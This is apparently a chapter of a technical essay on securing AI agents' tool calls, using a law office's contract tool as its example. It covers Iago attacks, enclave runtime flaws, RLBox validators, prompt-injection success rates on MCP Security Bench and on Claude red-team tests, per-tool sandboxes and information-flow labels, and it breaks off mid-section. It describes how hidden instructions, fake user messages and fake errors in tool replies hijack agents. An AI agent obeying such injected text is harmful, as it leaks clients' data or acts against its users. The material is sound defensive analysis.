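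Testing cannot prove how the model will behave. A model that makes a harmful call in 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent tests (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Baig and colleagues conclude that a security argument should not depend on the model choosing correctly, and that the interface should make the harmful request impossible to express.

Taken to its limit, this would turn the agent back into the document software, with a button that always runs the contract tool on the open file. That call would be as predictable as a call into an enclave, but someone would have to anticipate every task and write a button for it. Less restrictively, the host could offer only the tools the current task needs. While the lawyer is asking for renewal dates, the model could use the contract tool but not email. To send the table to the client, the lawyer would have to start a second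 task, in which the model would again choose what to write and which address to use.

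## What tools send back and how the host acts on it

Isolating the contract tool's memory limits what the tool can change directly, but the host still receives the tool's reply, because it called the tool to get it. If the host acts on a false or hostile reply, the host itself does the damage, using its own rights, even though the memory isolation hasn't failed.

### Iago attacks

*Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) studies this problem for a protected program on a hostile operating system. It assumes that the operating system can neither read nor change the program's memory. The program still needs system calls, for example to get more memory or read a file, and the operating system can return any value in response. The attacks are named after the character who ruins Othello by lying to him.

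The simplest attack needs only one false number:

1. The program asks the operating system for 1,024 bytes of new memory.
2. The operating system returns an address in the program's own stack, which is already in use.
3. The program reads 1,024 bytes of input to that address. This overwrites a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends.
4. The function ends, and the processor continues at a place the attacker chose.

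Memory protection does not stop this, because the program has every right to write to its own stack.

Checkoway and Shacham's main target was a four-line C program that requests 100 bytes of memory and exits. It uses malloc, the standard memory allocator, which gets the start and end addresses of available memory from the operating system. Malloc subtracts the start address and the size of the request from the end address, and stores the result just after the requested block. By returning false addresses, the operating system can choose both the number and where malloc stores it, and so overwrite a return address. In the demonstration, the program printed "Hi there!", although none of its four lines prints anything. A related attack caused a server program from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to reveal its private key.

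The experiments showed that protecting memory is not enough. They used a modified Linux system without a real protection product, so they did not show that any particular product was vulnerable.

An operating system's answer can be harmful even when it looks valid. The Apache web server started several processes with the same pool of random data, and each process mixed in its own process ID and the time so that its random numbers would differ from the others'. If the operating system gives a second process the same ID and time as the first, both produce the same numbers. An attacker can then replay a recorded connection to the second process, and a customer's payment may go through twice. A trustworthy operating system may also reuse the ID of a process that has ended, so to detect the danger, a checker would have to account for Apache's use of the ID to vary its random numbers as well as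 to name the process.

Earlier researchers had suggested that checking an operating system's answers would be easier than computing them. Checkoway and Shacham suspected that the difference was smaller than expected, since checking memory management might require a complete understanding of the system's algorithms. The law office has a similar difficulty with the contract table, because someone has to read the contract to confirm a renewal date, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

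### Missing checks in enclave software

Most enclave developers rely on a runtime, a library that handles everything passing between the enclave and its host. In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) reviewed eight open-source runtimes by hand, including those from Intel, Microsoft and Google. They found 35 vulnerabilities, at least one in every runtime.

Several were Iago attacks. Microsoft's Open Enclave obtained an attestation report from the host in two calls. The first call returned the report's size, and the enclave reserved that much memory. The second call filled the memory and returned a second size, which the runtime passed on without checking it against the first. A hostile host could return a small size and then a large one, causing the program using the report to read past the report's end. In one of Microsoft's example programs, this leaked up to 10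 kB of the enclave's memory.

Another attack, on the runtime SGX-LKL, exploited a common way of writing a long message in pieces. After each piece, the program moves forward by the number of bytes the operating system reports as written. If that number is too high, the program moves past the end of the message and outputs any secrets stored there.

Some runtimes had a faulty check. Fortanix wrote its runtime in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, and gave data from the host a special type. To confirm that a buffer was outside the enclave, the runtime added the buffer's length to its starting address. A very large length could push the sum past the largest 64-bit number and wrap it around to a small one. If the enclave was near the top of the address space, the runtime could then accept a buffer inside it as being outside.

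The order of checks matters too. The code that Intel's interface generator produced measured the length of a string before checking that the string was outside the enclave. The code always rejected a bad address eventually, but an attacker could count the steps of the measurement and learn where the zero bytes were in the enclave's memory. Van Bulck and colleagues used this to recover an encryption key after 881 encryptions on average.

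The developers confirmed the reports and fixed their code. They were specialists writing software whose main purpose was to guard the boundary, so an ordinary programmer who adds a sandbox to an existing program will probably miss checks too.

### Tainted data in Firefox

Firefox uses dozens of third-party libraries to decode images, sound and fonts, and a bug in one of them can give an attacker control of the page. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes moving such libraries into sandboxes. Firefox's code had always relied on the data the libraries returned, and the researchers missed many necessary checks when they changed that code by hand. They found many of these mistakes only after building RLBox, a tool to find them.

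RLBox gives every value that comes out of a sandbox a tainted type, so an integer becomes a `tainted<int>`. Firefox can copy a tainted number or add to it, but the result is tainted too. If a programmer uses a tainted value to decide what the program does next, or passes it to code that expects an ordinary number, the compiler reports an error at that line. To remove the taint, the programmer writes a validator, a short function that checks the value and returns an ordinary one. This is a simple form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and blocks any flow that the labels forbid.

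Suppose the law office's host runs the contract tool in such a sandbox and reserves a buffer of 4,096 bytes for the finished table. The tool returns the table's length, and the host copies that many bytes into the buffer. Because the length is tainted, the compiler rejects the copying instruction until the programmer adds a validator. The programmer might write either of the two below:

| Length returned by the tool | Validator: at most 4,096 | Validator: from 0 to 4,096 |
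|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5,000 | Rejects | Rejects |
| −1 | Accepts | Rejects |

The first validator is unsafe, although it looks reasonable, because it sets no lower limit on the length. C's standard function for copying memory treats every length as non-negative and on a 64-bit machine interprets −1 as about 18 quintillion, so the host would write far past the end of the buffer. Firefox's JPEG code similarly checked the number of image bytes to skip only against an upper limit, so a negative number could have moved the reading position to before the start of the buffer.

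Even the correct validator fails if the tool can change the length after the check. If the host reads the length from shared memory twice, another thread in the sandbox could replace 1,200 with 5,000 between reads. RLBox provides a validator that first copies the value into the host's own memory, and the compiler reports an error if the programmer uses the simpler kind on shared data.

For six libraries, RLBox identified 100 places that needed a check. The researchers covered them with 35 different validators, which averaged two to four lines of code each. Moving a library into a sandbox took a little over two days on average. Writing the validators was the hardest part because it required knowing what each library should return. RLBox can detect a missing validator, but it can't check whether an existing one is correct.

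Firefox deliberately leaves decoded pixels unchecked and passes them straight to the screen, because copying them would be slow and a hostile pixel can only spoil the picture. The safety of unchecked data therefore depends on what the receiving program can do with it. Unchecked text from a tool is more dangerous in an agent, because the model that reads it can request tool calls.

### Why free text has no complete check

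The host can check much of the contract tool's table in the same way. A validator could require that:

- the renewal date is a real date, later than the date of signature
- the sum is a positive number with a currency code
- each party's name appears word for word in the contract.

These rules reject malformed replies but do not detect a renewal date that is one month late. Requiring the date to appear in the contract would help, but a contract usually contains several dates and the tool could return the wrong one. The rule about names also has a gap. The other party may have written the contract, and could have included an instruction to the model as the name of a subsidiary, which would pass.

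Free text is even harder to check. Suppose the lawyer asks for a summary of the termination clause and the tool returns "Email notice of termination to the supplier at least 60 days before renewal". This may be an accurate summary or an attempt to make the agent send the email, and a check that examines only the words cannot distinguish the two.

RLBox works because the compiler can reject a program that misuses a tainted value. There is no equivalent check when a model reads a tool's reply. The host combines the lawyer's question and the tool's reply into one sequence of text, and any part of that sequence can affect the model's output. The host can put markers around the reply to show where it came from, but the markers are also text in that sequence. Training can make a model more likely to treat the marked text as data, but it can't guarantee this.

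The host could track the label in its own code instead. But everything the model writes after reading the reply may depend on it, so every later tool call would be tainted. The host would then have to block those calls, ask the lawyer about each one, or keep the text away from the model that makes them.

An instruction in a tool's result may come from someone other than the tool's author. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes a malware check and then delivers a project description containing hidden instructions. Anthropic's agent hosts can therefore have a classifier, often a small and fast model, inspect tool results before the main model reads them. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier is imperfect.

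A value also loses its label when one program writes it to a file and another program opens that file. In July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that trusted programs outside coding agents' sandboxes had acted on what the agents wrote, even though the sandboxes were intact.

### How often models follow instructions in tool results

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents resist hostile tools. They altered 304 working tools from a public MCP platform to make 405 attack tools. They then combined these with 65 ordinary tasks and six harmful goals, such as changing stored data or stopping a running program, to produce 2,000 attack instances of 12 types. The tools actually ran, and the researchers checked the agent's files and processes afterwards to see whether each attack had worked.

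Across ten models, the attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average. The most effective type, at 76.5%, used a tool that requested an argument it did not need, such as the name of the user's model. Four types relied on what a tool sent back:

| Content of the tool's reply | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message that pretends to come from the user | 45.69% | 0.33% (GPT-5) | 91.80% (GPT-4o-mini) |
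| A false error message with instructions for fixing it | 39.21% | 1.31% (GPT-5) | 85.25% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Outside data with hidden instructions, from an honest tool | 20.00% | 0% (five models) | 75.00% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| A referral to a second tool, which requests an unneeded argument | 53.75% | 8.75% (Qwen3 30B) | 93.75% (GPT-4o-mini) |

A model that resisted one attack could still be vulnerable to another. GPT-5 almost never obeyed the false user or the false error, but it followed instructions hidden in outside data in 30% of cases. The results for hidden instructions are the least precise. Every model's rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each model was tested on only about 20 cases.

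Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to exploit, consistent with results from the earlier MCPTox benchmark, and they attribute this to better tool use and instruction following. Their evidence is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall attack rate (19.74%), but it completed only 34% of its ordinary tasks, and a model that often fails to use tools correctly will also fail at harmful calls. GPT-5, however, completed 84% of its tasks and had a below-average attack rate of 37.17%.

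The researchers also tested a defense that uses a separate model trained to recognize risky tool use. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.91%. When an attack comes through a tool's reply, the tool's description and arguments can look normal, and the harmful text appears only after the call.

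The models in MSB date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do much better in similar tests. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. When the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt the attack between them, the success rate was 5% to 6%. For its browser tests, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work.

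The table adds figures for other Claude models. The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
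| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general injection test | Not given | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general injection test | Not given | 2.0% after 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026).

A model's resistance to attacks can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical interface the attack success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1% with safeguards on. Safeguards helped Opus 4.8 much more when it operated a browser, cutting the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. A law office should therefore look for a figure measured on the kind of agent it uses, with the same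 safeguards.

### A low rate when the attacker can retry

If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.1%, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999^100). Anthropic measured a lower rate for Opus 4.7, 5% to 6%. The difference is larger for Opus 4.5, where the formula gives 99% after 100 attempts and the measured rate was 63%. This is probably because attacks almost always fail in some test scenarios and succeed quickly in others, so more attempts at a hard scenario add little. Retrying still multiplied the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.7 by at least 50.

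An attacker can often retry with little effort. The other party to a deal can send several drafts of a contract, each with different hidden text, and a tool that the office calls every day can vary its replies. An attacker who doesn't care which office is compromised can also try many at once. If the rate of 5% after 100 attempts held for 1,000 law offices, about 50 would be compromised. The office could reduce the number of attempts by blocking a sender after the first attempt it detects, but it may not detect failed attempts.

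Testing cannot prove how a model will behave, even when no attack succeeds. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. A random sample of that size would still have about a 5% chance of missing a weakness that affects 2.3% of situations (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). Attackers do not choose situations at random, so the real risk may be higher.

The length check in the sandboxed contract tool has no such failure rate. It rejects −1 every time, because the result depends only on the number. Anthropic expects that defenses in the model will never be completely effective, so it combines them with limits on what the agent can reach. How much a 0.1% failure rate matters to the law office depends on those limits. If the agent can only produce a table, a successful injection produces one wrong table, and the tool's ordinary errors may be more frequent. If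 the agent can also open the whole contract folder and send email, one successful injection could expose every client.

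## Sandboxes built for agent tools

A successful injection can do only as much harm as the agent's tools permit, so restricting what each tool can access helps protect the host. Several recent designs restrict each tool separately. Wassette runs a tool inside a WebAssembly engine, Sandlock runs it as a restricted Linux process, and Adam and colleagues put small sandboxes inside the tool's code.

### Wassette: no access by default

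Microsoft's Wassette runs tools as WebAssembly components, which are Wasm modules with a typed description of their functions. The agent host connects to Wassette as it would to any MCP server, and Wassette presents each component's functions as tools. Microsoft's launch post demonstrates this with a tool that fetches web pages. If the contract tool's author had compiled it as a component, the law office would use it in much the same way:

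1. The lawyer asks the agent to load the tool from its address in a registry, and the host asks the lawyer to confirm the address.
2. Wassette downloads the component and adds its functions to the list of tools. The component starts with no access to files, the network or environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts, which often include access keys).
3. The model calls the tool with the location of a contract. The tool has no right to open the file, so the agent asks for permission and the lawyer grants read access to the contract folder.
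4. Wassette starts a fresh copy of the component with its own memory. The Wasmtime engine checks each attempt to open a file or a connection against the component's policy.
5. Wassette returns the table to the host, which adds it to the model's input.

A policy can list file paths with read or write access, individual network hosts and named environment variables. It applies to the whole component rather than to each call, so once the lawyer has approved the folder, the tool can read every contract in it, even if the call concerns only one.

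Microsoft's *MCP Threat Model* (2025) treats the agent as untrusted and states that Wassette cannot prevent prompt injection. If hidden text leads the model to misuse the contract tool, the tool still cannot do more than its policy allows. The office has to trust Wassette, Wasmtime, the operating system beneath them and whoever sets the policy.

Setting the policy looks like the weak point. Wassette has built-in tools that grant file and network permissions while the agent is running. In the launch post, the agent itself requests these permissions, so the host's confirmation prompt may be the only thing stopping an injected request from gaining wider access. The post also advises users to type "please fix the permission errors" when an agent gets stuck, which could get them into the habit of approving whatever the agent requests next.

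A component in the sandbox has no shared memory or direct network access, but it can still leak data through covert channels by varying how long it works or by hiding data in the table it returns. The threat model also includes the claim, which is too strong, that the sandbox prevents such leaks because all data has to pass through a controlled interface.

### Which tools can run as WebAssembly

According to the launch post, the biggest barrier to adopting Wassette is converting existing programs. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, ran into the same barrier while building a scanner for MCP tools. The scanner plants marked values in a tool's files and settings, runs the tool in a Wasm sandbox if it can, and looks for the values in the tool's output. Of 30 test programs in four languages, 12 ran directly as Wasm, 3 ran with an adapter, and 15 ran only as native programs.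 None of the eight Python programs ran directly. The researchers assembled this set for testing, so the proportions may differ in a public registry.

They also tried 91 popular MCP repositories, mostly as native programs, and completed a basic scan of 35. Of the 56 failures, 50 occurred while building or starting the software. A host repackaging third-party tools automatically would face these problems before it reached the Wasm step.

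The scanner also recovered descriptions of 1,127 tools, 500 of which involved network access. A policy of no network access would suit the contract tool, but many other tools would need an exception, and their descriptions do not reliably show which ones. In a deeper test of 33 repositories, 4 showed network activity that the scanner had not predicted from their descriptions. One was a configuration tool that tried to contact an outside server.

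Tan and colleagues conclude that Wasm is useful when a tool has a portable version or an adapter. Unmodified tools have to run natively, and untrusted ones need an OS-level sandbox.

### Sandlock: a restricted process for each call

Sandlock, a sandbox of this kind, runs ordinary Linux programs, so the contract tool would need no conversion. *Sandlock* suggests that an MCP server can keep running and start a new process for each call, with a policy for the tool being called.

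The new process gives up rights before any of the tool's code runs. The Linux kernel enforces these restrictions through two features, neither of which requires administrator rights. Landlock limits which files and network ports the process can use, and seccomp blocks selected system calls.

Some decisions depend on values that are unknown until the tool runs, such as the address it tries to contact. The kernel pauses system calls that require these decisions and passes them to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so the tool cannot switch addresses after the check. The supervisor can also redirect the tool's file changes to a separate copy. The law office could then discard everything the contract tool wrote and keep only the table.

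Sandlock's policies can be more detailed than Wassette's. They can restrict web requests by method and path, for example to let the currency converter download one page of exchange rates but upload nothing. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the tool accepts a certificate issued for the sandbox. The host can also tighten a policy during a run. For example, it can withdraw network access once a package is installed and its tests begin, because installation usually needs the network and testing often doesn't.

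A host can also chain processes that have different rights. One process with no network access could read the contract and pass its output to another that can use the network but cannot open the folder. Sandlock does not examine the data passed between them, so the first process could still hide the contract's text in its output.

The office has to trust the kernel, the supervisor and the agent host. Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws and side channels. In a small test, all ten attempts to use or exceed a policy's permissions had the expected result. This confirms that the rules work but gives little evidence of how well they would resist a determined attacker. Sandlock also needs Linux 6.12 or later, so an office with Windows desktops could not use it directly.

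Proposed documentation for Landlock describes it as "the access-control layer of a sandbox, not the whole sandbox" (Salaün, 2026). A program that uses Landlock must also drop its other privileges and apply the restrictions to all of its threads. Sandlock does much of this work, so its supervisor has to be correct.

### Sandboxes inside the tool

A tool server may handle several requests at once from different users or tasks. Each request needs its own limits, which a single sandbox around the server cannot provide. Adam and colleagues therefore put a small sandbox around each operation in the tool's code that affects the outside world, such as writing a file or opening a connection. They call these operations effects.

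Their design would work as follows for the contract tool:

1. The author replaces each ordinary file or network operation with a version from a sandbox library. This version takes the limits for the current call as an extra argument.
2. A static analyzer, which examines code without running it, lists every effect the tool could have. It also checks that each effect has a sandbox and that the code never alters the limits. The resulting summary is called a synopsis.
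3. The server sends the synopsis when the host connects. Attestation is needed to show that the server is running the same code that the analyzer examined.
4. When the model requests a call, the host compares the synopsis with the policy for the current task. If the policy forbids network use and the synopsis shows an unsandboxed connection, the host refuses the call.
5. Otherwise the host sends the call along with its limits, such as read access to one contract. The sandbox checks the actual path before the tool opens the file and returns an error if it is not the permitted one.

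The design needs both the analyzer and the sandboxes. The analyzer cannot predict which file a tool will open, because the path is given only when the tool is called, so alone it would have to reject almost any tool that writes files. The sandboxes can check the path, but only if the tool's author has used them everywhere, and the host has no reason to trust that the author has.

The policies can depend on what the user is doing. A sample policy in the paper denies everything by default, allows file writes in the user's workspace if the user has asked for an edit, and forbids network connections if the session contains sensitive data. Neither the model nor the tool's author has to be trustworthy, though the threat model focuses more on a "negligent or confused tool developer" than on a skilled attacker. The office must still trust the policy, the host, the analyzer and the sandbox library.

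### A test on a real MCP server

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on an existing MCP server called developer, which offers tools for editing files and running commands. They wrote three scenarios, each with an intended version and a version in which something goes wrong:

- **Settings file.** A programmer asks the agent to test a connection to Anthropic's service, save an access key in the project folder and add instructions to `.bashrc`, a file of settings for the user's command line. In the faulty version, the model guesses the wrong folder for the key.
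- **Sensitive code.** A programmer works on an open-source library and a proprietary application through the same server. In the faulty version, the server also sends usage data to an outside address without disclosing it.
- **Publishing.** The agent copies a settings file and publishes the project, as in the leak described earlier. Only in the faulty version does the file contain a private key.

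The researchers recorded sessions with two small Claude models, then replayed the same messages under each form of protection. For the global sandbox, they placed one from Anthropic around the whole server with a fixed policy. An ideal protection would allow every intended version and block every faulty one.

| Scenario and version | No protection | Global sandbox | Static analysis only | Analysis with sandboxes inside the tool |
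|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings file, intended | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Settings file, faulty | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Sensitive code, intended | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sensitive code, faulty | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Publishing, intended | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Publishing, faulty | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

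The global sandbox gave the right result in three of the six cases, no more than with no protection. It stopped the misplaced key, but it also stopped the programmer's intended change to `.bashrc`, because its fixed policy forbids changes to such files. It could not detect whether a published project contained a key. Static analysis gave the right result in five cases. It failed when the programmer wanted to write files, because it could not show that the writes would stay in permitted folders.

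The combined design was right in all six scenarios. In the publishing scenario, it could either cut off the network entirely or hide only the settings file. Hiding only the file would still let the agent publish the rest of the project.

The designers chose the six cases themselves, so the results demonstrate the design but don't measure how often it works. The prototype also assumed that every prompt had a correct policy, including the knowledge that a file contained a key. In practice, a user or another language model would have to supply that policy, which may be the harder problem.

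The prototype works only for tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make analysis easier. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where the analyzer would probably reject more harmless calls. The analyzer also cannot check what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services. The network limits apply to whole domains, so a tool allowed to read posts on a social network can also publish them. If the host blocks a call late in a task, the earlier changes remain, which can leave the user's files half updated.

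### One sandbox around the whole agent

A single container around the agent is simpler than any of these designs, but everything inside it has the same access. The table shows how each design applies to the contract tool, assuming the software works as intended, the email token is inside the container and the office has written the narrowest policy each design supports.

| The contract tool tries to | Container around the agent | Wassette | Sandlock | Sandboxes inside the tool |
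|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email token | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read another contract | Succeeds | Succeeds if the lawyer approved the folder | Blocked if the policy names one file | Blocked |
| Contact its author's server | Depends on the container's network rules | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Report a false renewal date | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

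An outer sandbox is still useful because per-tool limits do not stop the harmful combinations described earlier, such as reading a contract with one tool and emailing it with another. An outer limit on network destinations applies to every tool, including any that the office forgot to restrict.

Containers do not always separate one user's work from another's. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined three kinds of agent and found that those for question answering and web search used a single tool container for several requests at once. A tool in such a container could keep data from one request and return it in another, which would break Lampson's rule that a confined program must not retain information between calls.

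OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, shows how a sandbox can fail in practice. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026. Of these, 39 concerned the boundary of the container in which the agent's tools ran, and two of those were critical. OpenClaw passed settings to Docker, the container software, without checking them, so the isolation depended on Docker's defaults. Anyone who could change the settings, for example through a malicious plug-in, could give the container control over Docker and from there over the computer. The fix added 691 lines of code.

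Another 77 advisories concerned the part of OpenClaw that decides which commands an agent may run. This check compared the text of each command with a list of approved commands, but the command line sometimes interpreted the text differently. Sandlock also lets a host inspect commands, but its developers rely on the kernel's limits for containment and treat inspection only as a signal, because a hostile program can rename or imitate any other.

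### Are separate processes affordable?

SFI's main attraction in 1993 was fast calls between host and guest, which mattered for a database query that made more than a million of them. Agents call tools much less often. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) recorded 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. An agent took an average of 8.8 model calls, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes to complete a user's request.

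During a short tool call, most of the wait is for the model. Codex took about 3.1 seconds at each step to produce the first token (a word or part of one), and a typical output of 214 tokens adds 3.5 seconds at its median speed of 61.3 tokens per second. Replacing 10.8 calls between processes with software fault isolation (SFI) calls would save only about 2 milliseconds per request, even on 1993 processors.

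Starting a new sandbox for every call takes longer than the call itself. The table shows each start-up time multiplied by 10.8 calls. The Wasmtime figure is the one given earlier, and the others are rounded from *Sandlock*, which measured its own start-up and Docker's on an ordinary workstation.

| Sandbox | Start-up time | Total for 10.8 calls | Share of a 258-second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime (Wasm) | 0.005 ms | 0.00005 s | Under 0.001% |
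| Sandlock (restricted process) | 6 ms | 0.06 s | 0.03% |
| Firejail or bubblewrap (restricted process) | 30 ms | 0.3 s | 0.1% |
| Firecracker (small virtual machine) | 100 ms | 1.1 s | 0.4% |
| gVisor (container with its own kernel layer) | 200 ms | 2.2 s | 0.8% |
| Docker (container) | 300 ms | 3.2 s | 1.3% |

*EffGen* (2026) reports a similar delay for a restricted process, 25 to 40 milliseconds per call to a tool that runs code. Sandlock's developers object that hundreds of milliseconds per command are noticeable when an agent runs dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would add 9 seconds to each minute of work and Firecracker would add 3. The law office makes only one call per contract, so even Docker's delay is small compared with the model's.

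*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tools accounted for 13% to 48% of total time, depending on the agent and the task, so the model is not always the slowest part. But this does little to strengthen the case for reducing the overhead of each call, because much of the time goes to a few very long calls. In the recordings by Zhu and colleagues, calls of more than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. A start-up time of 100 milliseconds hardly affects a call that lasts a minute.

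Large software environments are a more serious exception. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran 144 programming tasks in containers whose files took up 2.9 to 17.3 GB. Preparing the container and starting the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, compared with 40% to 45% for the model's reasoning. Most of the preparation time went into adjusting the ownership of the container's files, so it grew with their size. This delay is tolerable once per task but not on every call, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that container images this large rule out using extra containers for finer control.

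A host can avoid repeating this work by preparing a tool once and copying the running process. Sandlock can make about 1,900 restricted copies per second this way. If the host copies the process before the tool receives any contract, each call starts without data from earlier ones, as Lampson's rule requires.

SFI's speed still matters when a program makes the calls instead of the model. Some hosts let the model write a short script that calls tools in a loop. If a script checked 20 clauses in each of 1,000 contracts and started a new sandbox for each check, start-up alone would take 100 minutes with Docker, 33 minutes with Firecracker and 2 minutes with Sandlock, but a tenth of a second with Wasmtime. For the ordinary tool loop, the better reasons to choose Wasm are that a component starts with no access and that the same file runs on different operating systems.

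### Remote tools and skills made of text

None of these designs lets a host confine a remote tool without outside cooperation. Wassette can also offer components over a network, but then the server's operator runs the sandbox and controls its policy. Adam and colleagues' design can extend to a remote server, but only if its author adds the sandboxes and its operator supplies attestation. Without that cooperation, the law office can control only what it sends to the tool.

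A skill that is only text contains no code for a sandbox to run. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw had no boundary between a loaded skill and the rest of the agent, so the agent trusted the skill's text as much as instructions from the person running the agent. One skill, disguised as a financial data tool, included instructions for users to first install a helper program, which was malware. The agent only had to relay these instructions, and a user who followed them would run the malware outside the agent, where no policy on tool calls applied.

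Sandboxes still limit what a skill's text can achieve through the agent's own tools. If the email tool can send messages only to the office's clients, a skill that directs the agent to email contracts to a stranger will fail. To get that protection, the office has to restrict the tools it already trusts as well as the ones it downloads.

### Careless code or hostile code?

Designers disagree about how strongly a tool needs to be isolated. Sandlock's developers list the dangers on a programmer's computer as unintended deletions, access to secret keys, connections to an attacker's server and downloaded scripts that run unchecked. None of these requires exploiting a flaw in the kernel, and a virtual machine would permit all of them if it contained the user's files and had an open network connection. The developers also attribute a growing class of failures to untrusted data, such as a web page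 that hijacks the model, rather than to untrusted code.

The developers assume that a tool may run code an attacker has influenced, and they recommend a small virtual machine when mutually hostile customers share a computer. They do not go as far as arguing that agents mostly run careless rather than hostile code and that heavy isolation therefore misses the main risk.

The malicious skills found in 2026 are a reason not to assume that third-party code is merely careless. They were a small share of most collections, but a user needs to install only one, and attackers can promote theirs. Hostile code may also probe for flaws that careless code would never trigger. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) tested a sandbox that, like Sandlock, builds on Landlock and seccomp. The sandbox stopped an attempt to send out secrets, but not an attack that used a known kernel flaw to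 alter data seen by another container. A small virtual machine stopped the kernel attack but let the secrets out, so stopping both attacks required using the two together.

Red Hat, which sells the virtual-machine product in the test, gave the virtual machine no network filter, so the leak resulted from the configuration. A strict firewall would have blocked the leak. The kernel result is harder to discount, because the flaw had been in Linux since 2017 and any sandbox that shares a kernel with the rest of the computer depends on that kernel being sound.

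In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that people use agents because they are flexible, but that this flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything about what they will decide. The guarantee should therefore come from a deterministic layer outside the agent. Brooker proposes running the agent in an isolated environment whose only exit is a gateway that checks every tool call against a policy. If the policy limits refunds to the original price and to one per order, the company knows the most it can lose on any order, whatever a prompt injection makes the model do. Amazon sells a gateway of this kind, but the reasoning does not depend on the product.

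These arguments are more compatible than they look. Sandlock's developers are right that strong isolation is of little use with a loose policy, and most of the malicious skills described earlier needed only the access the user's account already had. A law office should therefore start by narrowing each tool's files and network addresses. But start-up time is no longer a good reason to stop there, because a small virtual machine adds about a tenth of a second per contract. It also uses memory and needs maintenance, but that seems reasonable for protection against the next kernel flaw when a stranger's tool reads confidential contracts.

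## Limiting what leaves through channels the agent needs

Even in a well-designed sandbox, data can escape through calls that the user wants the agent to make. In the example from Adam and colleagues described earlier, a developer's agent copied a configuration file containing a secret key into a new project and then published the project. Blocking the network would have prevented the leak, but also the task. If the file had contained only debugging options, the same calls would have been harmless. A rule based only on the tool and the destination would therefore either allow the leak or block the harmless case. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) notes the same limit in its own system, where read access to a secret key and permission to publish files are together enough to leak the key.

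### Masking an agent's outputs

For agents, Lampson's masking rule means that someone other than the tool should decide as much as possible about each outgoing message. If the law office's agent emails each client a renewal date, the host could take the recipient from the client file, send every email at 5 p.m. and allow only a date within the next ten years.

The contract tool would then control only the date. With about 3,650 possible dates, each email could carry at most 11.8 bits (log2(3,650)). A 200-character free-text comment could carry about 1,314 bits (200 × log2(95), for the 95 printable ASCII characters), enough for five 256-bit keys.

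The developer could apply the rule by approving a list of files before the agent publishes anything. This would catch the key only if the developer noticed the configuration file on the list.

Masking works poorly for prose, because nobody can specify the wording of a contract summary in advance without writing the summary. Information-flow control instead tracks where the data in a message came from and who may read it, regardless of the wording.

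### Labels on a contract

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data an integrity label, which shows whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. For example, a lawyer might ask the agent to compare a supplier's draft contract with an office memo that states the most the client would pay, and to email the client a summary.

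| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The supplier's draft contract | Untrusted | Lawyer, client, supplier |
| The memo on the client's highest price | Trusted | Lawyer, client |
| Anything the model writes after reading all three | Untrusted | Lawyer, client |

The host uses the labels as follows:
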